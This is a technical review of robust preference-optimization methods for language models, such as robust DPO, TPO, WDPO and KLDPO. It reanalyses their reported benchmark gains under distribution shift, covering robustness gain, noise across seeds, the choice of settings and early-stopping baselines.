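A pure prompt shift changes how often each prompt occurs, but not the probability that people prefer one response to another for a given prompt. Suppose a model ranks 95% of pairs correctly on everyday questions and 70% on programming questions. If a tenth of the training prompts are about programming, its in-distribution preference accuracy is 92.5%. If half of the users' prompts are about programming, its accuracy falls to 82.5%. More programming data would recover the lost accuracy, and a model that had learned the right preference for every prompt would not lose any.

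An exact-answer benchmark also replaces the standard. An annotator may prefer the clearer of two explanations even if its final number is wrong, whereas the benchmark counts only the number. It also has no response pairs, so preference accuracy and the label-change rate have no meaning there. The tests in this section range between these extremes:

| Test | Prompts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
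| HHH-Alignment | Requests that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | Ranking the more helpful, honest or harmless answer higher |
| MT Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Ranking the better of two models' answers higher |
| RewardBench, reasoning part | Mathematics and programming problems | Ranking the correct solution above a faulty one |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | Exam questions, puzzles and formatting instructions | Producing an answer that a program marks as correct |

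None of these shifts changes only the prompts. Researchers could come close to that by training on HelpSteer2 prompts and testing on UltraFeedback prompts, with the same model writing all the responses and ArmoRM labelling both sets. Both Xu and colleagues, and Jian and Yang, already use ArmoRM to label these two datasets.

### How the total variation method treats a batch

Mandal and colleagues minimize the worst-case DPO loss over distributions within total variation distance $\rho$ of the training data. For each small batch, their algorithm reweights the examples to make the loss as high as possible while moving at most a share $\rho$ of the total weight, then takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss.

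The solution takes weight from the pairs with the lowest loss and gives it to the pair with the highest loss. Mandal and colleagues train DPO with eight pairs per processor. If each processor reweights its own batch, every pair starts at 12.5%. With a radius of 0.2, the pair with the highest loss rises to 32.5%, the pair with the lowest loss drops to zero and the next lowest drops to 5%. With a radius of 0.8, the pair with the highest loss has 92.5% of the weight. With a radius of 1 it has all of it, so training ignores the other seven.

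A small batch can miss the shift that the method should guard against. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up one pair in 10,000 and has a loss of 5, while all other pairs have a loss of zero. At a radius of 0.2, the true worst-case loss is about 1.0, because an adversary could move a fifth of the weight onto the rare prompts. But fewer than 0.1% of random batches of eight contain such a prompt, so the worst-case loss within batches averages only 0.0013. The method then gives almost no protection against an increase in those prompts.

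Mandal and colleagues give a proof that this discrepancy shrinks as batches grow, but one step appears to be wrong. That step uses the average of the weights as an upper bound on their root-mean-square, which is always at least as large as the average. For rare enough prompts, the discrepancy in the example above stays large however big the batch is, which contradicts the stated bound.

### Reward models and the reasoning gain

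Mandal and colleagues train on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which combines several public preference datasets. They first train reward models with the same reweighting and test them on RewardBench, which has preference pairs in four categories. The figures below are accuracies for the chat version of Gemma-2B, averaged over five training runs, with standard errors.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
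|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8 ± 1.8% | 72.3 ± 0.4% |
| Radius 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9 ± 0.3% | 72.7 ± 0.1% |
| Radius 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4 ± 1.6% | 72.9 ± 0.5% |
| Radius 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1 ± 7.3% | 61.0 ± 4.0% |
| Radius 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7 ± 10.9% | 46.4 ± 8.7% |

The best robust model leads the standard one by 0.6 points on average, about one standard error of the difference. Its accuracy is 4.6 points higher on reasoning and 2.5 points lower on hard chat questions. The reasoning lead is a little under two standard errors and is the largest across four categories and six radii, so some of it is probably luck.

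Mandal and colleagues single out reasoning and report larger gains on parts of it, including 23.4 points on a set of mathematics problems. That gain comes from one training run at a radius of 0.4. The run was not typical, since over five runs at the same radius, overall reasoning accuracy is 14.7 points below the standard model's. The other gains, of 2.4 to 5.5 points on three sets of programming problems, come from the same series of single runs, at radii of 0.6 and 0.8. Each of these is the best of six radii on a set of 164 pairs, where sampling error alone is about 3 points.

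The mathematics problems make up half of the reasoning score. The standard model ranks 47.7% of them correctly, which is no better than guessing, compared with about 83% of the programming pairs. A method can therefore raise the reasoning score considerably by improving on the mathematics problems alone. On Mistral-7B, a larger model, the standard reward model has a higher RewardBench average (79.3%) than the robust version at any radius. The mathematics score there falls at a radius of 0.1 and rises at 0.2.

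The standard and robust reward models perform similarly on both HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. The standard model scores 83.3% on HHH-Alignment and 72.7% on MT Bench, while the robust versions score 81.0 to 83.8% and 71.9 to 73.6%. The models had trained on data somewhat similar to HHH-Alignment, since Unified-Feedback includes HH-RLHF, which also concerns helpfulness and harmlessness. When Mandal and colleagues remove HH-RLHF from the training data, the standard model's score on HHH-Alignment drops to 78.2%.

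The results on that smaller training set also give some measure of the noise, because they include two runs of the standard model. One is listed with the total variation method and the other with a chi-squared version, but standard training uses neither distance. The two runs differ by 1.2 points on Unified-Feedback, 1.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT Bench. Most of the robust models' leads are no larger than these differences.

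### Robust DPO on the same tests

The results for DPO look better. Each entry below is the preference accuracy after training on the 400,000 pairs. Unified-Feedback is the in-distribution test, and the other two are shifted.

| Training | Gemma-2B: Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT Bench | Mistral-7B: Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
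| Radius 0.1 | 61.3% | 68.9% | 61.9% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| Radius 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 78.7% | 69.4% |
| Radius 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 71.5% | 80.6% | 72.1% |
| Radius 0.6 | 63.8% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 72.2% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Radius 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 73.1% |
| Radius 1.0 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

On Gemma-2B, robust DPO with a radius of 0.8 beats DPO by 3.5 points in-distribution, but by 1.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.4 on MT Bench, so its robustness gains are −2.1 and −1.1 points. The pattern reverses on Mistral-7B, where robust DPO with a radius of 0.4 leads by 2.0 points in-distribution, 5.1 on HHH-Alignment and 4.4 on MT Bench. Its robustness gains there are 3.1 and 2.4 points.

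The Mistral result is the paper's best evidence for its method, but HHH-Alignment is a very small test. All the published Mistral scores on it are multiples of 1/216, so it probably contains 216 pairs, and the 5.1-point lead is a difference of 11 pairs. If the two models ranked 30 pairs differently, a net difference of 11 would be about two standard errors. Mandal and colleagues report errors for Gemma-2B that are often only 0.1 or 0.2 points at small radii, but these seem to measure variation between training runs scored on the same test pairs, which would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of pairs.

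Choosing the radius is also difficult. Mandal and colleagues note that intermediate radii do best on the shifted datasets, but a developer would have to choose without seeing those results. A developer who chose by the Unified-Feedback score would pick a radius of 0.6 for Mistral-7B, which works well on both shifted tests, but 1.0 for Gemma-2B, which loses 4.7 points on HHH-Alignment.

It is also odd that the in-distribution score rises with the radius, because a worst-case objective should give up some average performance in return for protection. A single epoch of ordinary DPO may be too little training, and concentrating on hard pairs may speed up learning. Training ordinary DPO for longer would test this.

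The theory does not explain the gains on the shifted tests either. If none of the test prompts occur in the training data, the total variation distance between the two datasets is 1, the maximum. Only a radius of 1 would cover such a shift, and that radius has the worst HHH-Alignment score for both models. Smaller radii may help as a training method, but their worst-case guarantee does not cover these datasets.

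Accuracy here may also differ from ranking by the DPO margin. When Mandal and colleagues evaluate models on RewardBench after reinforcement learning, they count a pair as correct if the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, without dividing by the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and a shorter, rejected response −40, and training moves these to −55 and −48. The DPO margin is positive because training made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the pair still counts as wrong because the rejected response has the higher probability.

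They probably score DPO models the same way, because DPO's accuracy on the mathematics problems is 13.2%, close to the 14.1% after standard reinforcement learning. Scores so far below 50% suggest that the base model assigns lower probability to the correct solutions, perhaps because they are longer. In this experiment, with 20,000 training pairs, a radius of 1 raises the mathematics score to 52.1% and barely changes the programming scores. The large reasoning gain takes the model from systematically wrong rankings on mathematics to roughly chance.

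### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2 combines six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain mostly academic multiple-choice questions, with GPQA's at graduate level. BBH and MuSR test reasoning, and MuSR uses long stories such as murder mysteries. MATH-Hard contains difficult competition problems, and IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

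Jian and Yang fine-tune three Llama models on UltraFeedback and evaluate them on all six. They sample responses to each prompt, use ArmoRM to pick the best and worst, and train for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$. The table compares ordinary DPO with their robust method, TPO, at a label radius of 0.01, the only nonzero value they report for every model size.

| Benchmark | 1 billion: DPO | TPO | 3 billion: DPO | TPO | 8 billion: DPO | TPO |
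|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 20.0% | 20.5% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| BBH | 35.6% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 45.9% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| GPQA | 23.2% | 23.7% | 28.0% | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 8.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| IFEval | 51.3% | 53.0% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| MuSR | 31.6% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 37.4% | 38.0% | 37.4% |

TPO's lead averages 0.3 to 0.5 points, and most of it comes from IFEval. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. The smallest model scores below that, so a half-point difference there means little.

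TPO's lead on IFEval is more consistent, at 1.7 to 2.1 points for all three models. At other label radii it reaches 4.1 points for the 3-billion model and 4.2 for the 8-billion model. The 8-billion model's score rises from 77.6% at a label radius of zero to 79.6% at 0.005, then falls to 77.5% at 0.01. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a single score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and this rise and fall may be noise. With a label radius of zero, TPO still protects against changes in groups and prompts, and it leads by 2.2 points on the 8-billion model. Protection against changed labels may therefore not explain much of the improvement.

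Xu and colleagues also use the leaderboard and fine-tune the same three Llama models with preferences generated by ArmoRM, but they take their prompts from HelpSteer2. They report that WDPO and KLDPO consistently outperform DPO across their alignment tasks. In Jian and Yang's comparison on the 1-billion-parameter model, WDPO averages 28.0% on the leaderboard against 28.3% for DPO, and it is 3.4 points worse on IFEval. This does not refute the original result, because the training data differ and the tuning of WDPO's radius may too, but it suggests that the advantage depends on the set-up.

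### How much of a gain is avoided damage?

Ordinary DPO can make a model worse at tasks that the preference data do not cover. Suppose a model scores 20% on a mathematics benchmark before preference training, 5% after DPO and 19% after a robust method. The robust method leads DPO by 14 points only because it did less damage. If the model had started at 10%, 5 points of the lead would come from avoiding damage and 9 from improvement. Telling the two cases apart requires the score before preference training.

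Jian and Yang's leaderboard tables leave out the models' scores before DPO. After DPO, their 8-billion-parameter model scores 19.5% on MATH-Hard, below the 3-billion-parameter model's 21.4%. The 8-billion model is from an earlier Llama release and may have started lower, or DPO may have harmed it more. The small gap between DPO and TPO on MATH-Hard doesn't show which, since both methods could have done the same damage.

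Mandal and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments show how a weak baseline can mislead. On Mistral-7B, they report that standard training gives 31.3% accuracy on MT Bench, well below chance, while the robust version with a radius of 0.1 reaches 57.8%. This 26.5-point lead is far larger than robust DPO's best lead on MT Bench, 5.5 points, but ordinary DPO scores 67.7% from the same base model. The standard reinforcement learning run probably failed, so the comparison mostly measures that failure.

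The strength of a DPO baseline depends on settings that vary between papers, especially the drift penalty $\beta$. At the DPO optimum, a reward difference of 0.05 between two responses changes their relative probability by a factor of 1.6 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but by a factor of 148 if $\beta$ is 0.01, so training with the lower value can do far more damage to unrelated abilities. Many robust methods limit large margins or add a penalty, which restrains the same drift, so they would beat a low-$\beta$ baseline on a leaderboard even if the preferences never changed. Comparing the robust method with DPO at several values of $\beta$ and several training lengths would show whether it offers any benefit beyond what DPO gets from being tuned to drift less.

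### Why a leaderboard gain is not preference robustness

The right answer to an exam question does not depend on who asks it, so if a model moves from users who want brief replies to users who want detailed ones, its MATH-Hard score does not measure how well it serves the new users. The leaderboard also has no in-distribution counterpart. Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs and accuracy on exam questions are different quantities, so subtracting a lead on one from a lead on the other would not give a meaningful robustness gain.

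Jian and Yang run four of the methods on both kinds of test with the same 1-billion-parameter base model, so their results allow a direct check. The preference test changes the mixing weight in the Emotion benchmark from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Method | Preference accuracy after the preference shift | Average leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| TPO | 88.3% | 28.8% |
| DPO | 86.9% | 28.3% |
| WDPO | 85.3% | 28.0% |
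| Dr. DPO | 82.9% | 29.0% |

Dr. DPO has the best leaderboard average but the worst accuracy under the preference shift. The two experiments used different training data, and the leaderboard scores are so close that another run could easily change their order. Still, anyone who used the leaderboard to choose a method for users with different preferences would have chosen the one that did worst under the preference shift.

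A leaderboard score is still useful as a check on side effects. A method that kept its preference accuracy under shift but lost half of its mathematics score would be a poor choice for most developers, and the results for TPO suggest that it loses little or no general ability compared with DPO. IFEval may come closer to measuring something that preference training is meant to teach, since people usually prefer responses that follow their instructions. A higher IFEval score could mean that the model has learned that preference better and can apply it to new prompts. To find out whether robust training caused the gain, researchers would also need to compare the methods on instructions drawn from the training distribution.

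## When does a better score under shift count as robustness?

A method that beats DPO everywhere also beats it under shift, so the robustness gain is its lead on the shifted test minus its lead on the in-distribution test.

### Robustness gain

Let $A_{\text{in}}$ be a model's preference accuracy on the in-distribution test and $A_{\text{shift}}$ its accuracy on the shifted test. The robustness gain is

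$$G = \big[A_{\text{shift}}(\text{robust}) - A_{\text{shift}}(\text{DPO})\big] - \big[A_{\text{in}}(\text{robust}) - A_{\text{in}}(\text{DPO})\big].$$

Suppose DPO scores 85% in-distribution and 75% under shift. A method that scores 90% and 80% leads by 5 points on both tests, so its gain is zero. A method that scores 85% and 80% does equally well under shift, but its gain is 5 points. Equivalently, the gain is DPO's drop under shift minus the robust method's drop, which is 10 − 10 for the first method and 10 − 5 for the second.

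A method should beat DPO on the shifted test as well as have a positive gain, because even a useless model can have a positive gain. A model that ranked every pair by tossing a coin would score 50% on both tests, trailing DPO by 35 points in-distribution and by 25 under shift. Its gain would be 10 points, because DPO loses accuracy under shift while random guessing stays at 50%.

### Effective robustness in image classification

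This problem came up earlier in image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

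They found that such drops follow a pattern. Across 78 models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the original test almost perfectly predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of that test. This gives a baseline $b(x)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model that scores $x$ on the standard test. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

$$E(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - b\big(A_{\text{in}}(f)\big).$$

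Robustness gain is a special case in which the baseline is the line of slope 1 through DPO's in-distribution and shifted scores, $b(x) = A_{\text{shift}}(\text{DPO}) + x - A_{\text{in}}(\text{DPO})$. It assumes that a one-point gain in-distribution normally comes with a one-point gain under shift.

That assumption is not quite right, because a harder test leaves more room for improvement. Suppose DPO scores 90% on the original test and 80% under shift, and another method makes a quarter fewer errors on each, scoring 92.5% and 85%. The robustness gain is 2.5 points, although the method reduced errors by the same proportion on both tests. Taori and colleagues fit their baseline to the log-odds of the accuracies, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 100%. A line of slope 1 through DPO's scores on that scale predicts 84.6% under shift for the new method, so its effective robustness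 is only 0.4 points.

Taori and colleagues also require a useful method to beat the model it started from under shift, which they call relative robustness. On a test of neighbouring video frames, models trained on deliberately misleading images have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50 models trained this way fall short of this requirement on average, scoring 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version under shift.

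Preference shifts raise a further difficulty because they can reverse the correct label. People had checked the labels in the image tests, so a perfect classifier would score the same on both. If a preference shift reverses the labels on 30% of pairs and the test otherwise keeps the same pairs, a model that has learned the old preferences perfectly scores 100% before the shift and 70% after it. A model that guesses at random on those pairs and follows the old preferences on the rest scores 85% on average both times. Avoiding the 30-point drop counts as a robustness gain, even though the model has learned nothing about the new preferences.

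### How TPO trains

The TPO paper has the most complete test of this kind. Jian and Yang build it from the Emotion dataset and use it to compare TPO with DPO, Dr. DPO, WDPO and three versions of TPO that each protect against only one type of shift.

Each training step of TPO does three things:

- It looks for a slightly different prompt that raises the loss. Words are discrete, so it adds a small vector $\delta$ to the numerical representation of the prompt and leaves the responses alone. The size limit is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \le 2\rho_X$, where $\rho_X$ is the prompt radius.
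- It raises the weight of groups with high loss, then moves the weights back if they have strayed further from the training proportions than the group radius allows.
- It updates the model on the reweighted loss, which includes the penalty on positive margins that comes from the label radius.

The search for a worse prompt takes a single gradient step of size 0.001. Jian and Yang try prompt radii from 0.0001 to 0.01, which limit $\delta$ to between 0.014 and 0.14. The step therefore reaches the limit only if the gradient norm is at least 14 at the smallest radius, or 140 at the largest. As Jian and Yang increase the prompt radius, performance rises at first and then levels off, as it would if the step no longer reached the limit. In that case, the actual protection depends on the step size rather than the radius.

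### The four shifts

As in the earlier Emotion test, the prompts are four tokens long and the training reward favours fear. The four shifted tests change the conditions as follows:

| Test | Change from training |
|---|---|
| Group | Six clusters of pairs with similar text, found by the K-means algorithm, go from 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% of the data to equal shares |
| Prompt | A synonym replaces at most one word per prompt, chosen from *feel, happy, sad, angry, afraid* and *love* |
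| Preference | The weight on anger rises from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Combined | All three at once |

The prompt shift is very mild. A prompt that contains none of the six words does not change, and Jian and Yang do not report how many prompts change.

The table gives average preference accuracy over three random seeds.

| Base model | Method | In-distribution | Group | Prompt | Preference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
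| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 86.87% | 81.80% | 83.17% | 82.93% | 82.60% |
| | Dr. DPO | 84.81% | 81.65% | 82.75% | 82.24% | 81.27% |
| | WDPO | 84.87% | 82.72% | 85.08% | 84.01% | 84.21% |
| | TPO | 86.95% | 84.61% | 85.47% | 85.44% | 85.25% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | DPO | 88.75% | 88.23% | 87.81% | 86.91% | 87.44% |
| | Dr. DPO | 84.16% | 84.65% | 83.73% | 82.87% | 85.51% |
| | WDPO | 87.53% | 87.24% | 87.78% | 85.28% | 86.71% |
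| | TPO | 90.57% | 89.11% | 89.14% | 88.25% | 88.31% |

TPO has the highest average accuracy in every column, which is Jian and Yang's main claim. On LLaMA, the other two robust methods, Dr. DPO and WDPO, score below plain DPO on all five tests, including the four where they should help.

The robustness gains, in percentage points, give a different picture. The coin-toss rows show what a model that ranked pairs at random would get.

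| Base model | Method | Group | Prompt | Preference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. DPO | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| | WDPO | +2.9 | +3.9 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| | TPO | +2.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| | Coin toss | +5.1 | +3.7 | +3.9 | +4.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Dr. DPO | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| | WDPO | +0.2 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| | TPO | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| | Coin toss | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +1.3 |

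On Qwen, WDPO and TPO meet both conditions because they have positive gains and beat DPO under every shift. WDPO scores 2 points below DPO in-distribution and 1.1 points above it under the preference shift, while TPO matches DPO in-distribution and scores 2.5 points above it under the preference shift. A developer would prefer TPO here even though WDPO's gain is larger.

On LLaMA, TPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 1.8 points in-distribution to 1.3 points under the preference shift. TPO is better than DPO on this benchmark, but the result is not evidence of robustness. Dr. DPO has the largest gain in the LLaMA half of the table, 2.7 points on the combined test, because it is so far behind in-distribution that its score has less room to fall.

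Jian and Yang also train larger models in both families. The next table averages TPO's lead over DPO across the four shifted tests.

| Base model | TPO's lead, shifted tests | TPO's lead, in-distribution | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.6 | 0.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 1.1 | +2.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.1 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.2 | 5.3 | −0.1 |

They single out the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model for its large gains, the largest of any model, but almost all of its 5.2-point lead is there without a shift. There is no obvious reason for a robust objective to add 5 points on the training distribution, so the DPO baseline may have been undertrained. They also note that, within each family, TPO helps more where DPO scores lower, and call this a headroom effect. The same effect led Taori and colleagues to use log-odds.

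On the log-odds scale, the four DPO models' scores under the preference shift lie close to a straight line in their in-distribution scores, which gives a rough baseline of the same kind. TPO is 4.9 points above this line on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.2 above on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but 0.5 and 1.3 points below it on the two LLaMA models. The DPO models deviate from the line by up to 1.2 points, so only the result for Qwen2.5-3B stands out. However, four models are few for fitting a baseline, and the test pairs may differ between base models if each model wrote its own responses.

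### Are the shifted tests harder?

A test can only reveal robustness if DPO does worse on it. On LLaMA, DPO loses half a point under the group shift and 0.9 points under the prompt shift. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with DPO scores higher on the prompt test (86.2%) than in-distribution (85.2%). In three of the four base models, DPO also does better on the combined test, which should be the hardest, than on the preference test. On Qwen2.5-3B the difference is 3 points.

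The preference shift is also milder than the change in alpha suggests. For random pairs and unrelated objectives, moving alpha from 0.2 to 0.8 would change about a third of the labels. If the test kept the same pairs, and DPO's error rate before the shift was the same on pairs whose labels changed as on the rest, its drops of 3.9 and 1.8 points would mean that only about 5% and 2% of the labels changed.

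Jian and Yang pair the best and worst of eight responses, which may explain this. Suppose the eight include a fearful text (0.1 for anger, 0.9 for fear), an angry text (0.9 and 0.1) and a joyful one (0.05 for both). At an alpha of 0.2, they score 0.74, 0.26 and 0.05, so the training pair is the fearful text and the joyful one. At 0.8, the angry text is best and the joyful one is still worst. A model that has learned the old rule perfectly also ranks the angry text above the joyful one, so it gets the new pair right. Only a pair with one fearful and one angry text would show that the model still follows the old rule, and this procedure rarely produces one as long as some responses show neither emotion.

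In the group test, worst-group accuracy falls under shift for every method on both of the smaller models, by as much as 5.2 points for WDPO on Qwen. This is odd because changing the proportions of the clusters should not change the accuracy within any of them. Small clusters add noise, but noise in a cluster with 3% of the data would tend to lower the in-distribution minimum, which would make the drop smaller. The two tests probably contain different pairs, some of them harder. Each test uses the same pairs for every method, so one unlucky draw would affect all the methods.

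### How much do three seeds settle?

A robustness gain combines four measured accuracies. If their errors are independent and accuracy $i$ has standard deviation $s_i$ across $n$ seeds, the standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2)/n}$.

On Qwen under the preference shift, the standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.49 for DPO, 0.29 and 0.65 for WDPO, and 0.70 and 1.13 for TPO. The standard error is therefore about 0.5 for WDPO's gain of 3.1 points and about 0.8 for TPO's gain of 2.4 points. WDPO's gain is clearly larger than seed noise. TPO's gain is about three standard errors from zero, but that is less convincing than it sounds because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

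On LLaMA, WDPO's gain of −0.4 has a standard error of 0.8, so it could easily be zero or slightly positive. TPO's gain of −0.5 is hardly more certain, since the other methods' scores on this test have standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 points. With this much noise, it would take about 30 seeds per method to distinguish a half-point gain from zero. Jian and Yang do not report standard deviations for the 3-billion-parameter models.

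These figures may overstate the error from training seeds and leave out the error from the choice of test pairs. A run that does well in-distribution probably also does well under shift, so some of the variation between seeds cancels in the gain. Computing the gain for each seed and then averaging would account for this. The error from the choice of test pairs does not cancel in the same way if the two tests use different pairs.

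### Choosing settings without seeing the shift

Robust methods have a radius, and often several other settings, that someone must choose. The choice depends on which validation data researchers use. The options differ in what they assume about the future:

| Validation data | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Drawn like the training data | Settings that do well without a shift also do well under one |
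| Drawn from a different shift | The future shift resembles the one used for validation |
| Drawn from the test shift | The developer already has data from the new distribution |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied this choice in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, using image classifiers trained on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested on a new one. They tried each of nine training methods with 20 random settings per test domain on seven datasets. They repeated the whole study three times, including the search over settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total. One method, ordinary training, minimizes the average loss, as DPO does. Another, group DRO, gives more weight to domains with higher loss, much as GRPO does with annotator groups. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains.

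| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best of the eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Training domains held out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| The test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any selection rule, and Group DRO scored below it under all three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute their baseline's strong results partly to careful tuning and a larger network. They do not claim that the other methods can never help.

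Among the datasets Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, Colored MNIST comes closest to a preference shift because the relation between image and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% against 58.5% for ordinary training when settings were chosen on the test domain. Its lead disappeared when settings were chosen on the training domains, where it scored 51.8% against 52.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they ask researchers to label any results whose settings were chosen on the test domain.

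*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still chooses settings on data from the test domain, which it compares to consulting an oracle, and averages over two seeds. Validation data that resemble the training data can also mislead. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), versions of a model that do well on such data often do badly on the shifted test. The proposed reason is that the validation data contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so selection favors models that rely on them.

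For the four shifts, Jian and Yang choose TPO's settings by average accuracy on validation data with the training proportions and an alpha of 0.2. This is fair, since the shifted tests play no part in the choice. But because the validation data have no shift, the procedure will favour settings that improve ordinary accuracy, whether or not they protect against a shift. That may be why TPO's lead on LLaMA is largest in-distribution. Jian and Yang do not state which radii the search chose, so the selected model could have had almost no protection against some of the shifts.

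Their label-flip experiment takes the opposite approach. They flip 10 to 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest reward differences, and tune each method on clean validation data. Because the test labels are also clean, this amounts to tuning on the test shift. All the methods benefit, so the comparison may still be fair, but a developer with corrupted data would usually have no clean labels to tune on. The search also tries only 1, 10 and 20% as rDPO's assumed flip rate, so it cannot find the right value when more labels are flipped. TPO overtakes the other methods at high flip rates when the flips target the pairs with the largest reward differences, while rDPO does best under random flips despite the restricted search.

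A compromise is to validate on a different shift from the one used for testing. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves one environment for choosing settings. In experiments that add an artificial misleading correlation, the correlation's strength in that environment is between its strengths in training and testing. On the Emotion benchmark, choosing the radii at one alpha and reporting results at another would still reveal the direction of the shift, so choosing them at a mix of anger and joy would be a stricter check.

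### Early stopping as a rival

Training for less time limits the margins much as TPO's label penalty does. At a margin of 1, the DPO loss falls at a rate of 0.27 as the margin grows. A label radius of 0.01 reduces the rate to 0.26, and a radius of 0.2 to 0.07. A small radius therefore changes little until the margins are large, and a DPO run that ends before then would give nearly the same model.

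Xu and colleagues are unusual in including early-stopped DPO as a baseline. In their leaderboard test on LLaMA-3.2-1B, they report DPO after 2, 4 and 6 epochs, which they label early-stopped, well fitted and overfitted. They train WDPO and KLDPO for 2 epochs to match the best of the three DPO runs. The averages below use their published scores, which are rounded to whole percentages.

| Method | IFEval | Average of the other five benchmarks | Average of all six |
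|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 epochs | 48% | 24.4% | 28.3% |
| DPO, 4 epochs | 48% | 23.4% | 27.5% |
| DPO, 6 epochs | 48% | 23.0% | 27.2% |
| KLDPO, temperature 0.1 | 53% | 24.0% | 28.8% |
| KLDPO, temperature 0.05 | 56% | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| WDPO, radius 0.01 | 52% | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| WDPO, radius 0.005 | 49% | 24.2% | 28.3% |

The best KLDPO run scores 2.2 points higher on average than the overfitted DPO run, but stopping DPO early reduces the gap to 1.0 point. That remaining gap comes entirely from IFEval, where early stopping doesn't change DPO's score. On the other five benchmarks, early-stopped DPO is level with the robust methods or slightly ahead of most of them. WDPO with the smaller radius has the same overall average as early-stopped DPO. So IFEval is the only benchmark on which the robust objective seems to provide a gain that early stopping does not.

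The experiments that change the preferences lack the same check. In Xu and colleagues' Emotion test, a DPO model stopped well before the full 40 epochs might also have looked robust. Plotting several such runs, with in-distribution score on one axis and shifted score on the other, would give the kind of baseline that Taori and colleagues use. To count as robust, a method would have to lie above the curve of DPO runs, not just beat a single run.

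### Equal search budgets

The number of settings researchers try for each method also affects the comparison. A full grid over the ranges Jian and Yang list for TPO has 640 combinations: 5 label radii, 4 group radii, 4 prompt radii, 4 step sizes for the group weights and 2 values of a penalty on the size of $\delta$. For the baselines, they try "comparable candidate sets" from the original papers where these exist and otherwise use the reported defaults. WDPO has essentially one robustness setting to tune, and DPO has none.

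A larger search finds a better model even if no method is better on average. If the settings' true accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 5 random settings will be about 0.6 points above average, and the best of 640 about 1.5 points above. The difference of roughly 1 point is as large as some of TPO's leads. The partial versions of TPO also have smaller grids, with 5 settings for label protection alone, 8 for prompt protection alone and 16 for group protection alone, so part of the full method's advantage over them could come from its larger grid.

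The baselines' low scores on LLaMA also point to unequal tuning. WDPO approaches ordinary DPO as its radius shrinks to zero, and so does Dr. DPO as its weighting becomes uniform. A search on in-distribution validation data that included very mild settings should therefore have found a version of either method that roughly matched DPO. Instead, Dr. DPO scores 4.6 points below DPO on the in-distribution test, and WDPO scores 1.2 below. This suggests that the candidate settings were too strong for this base model, so the results are weak evidence against the methods themselves.

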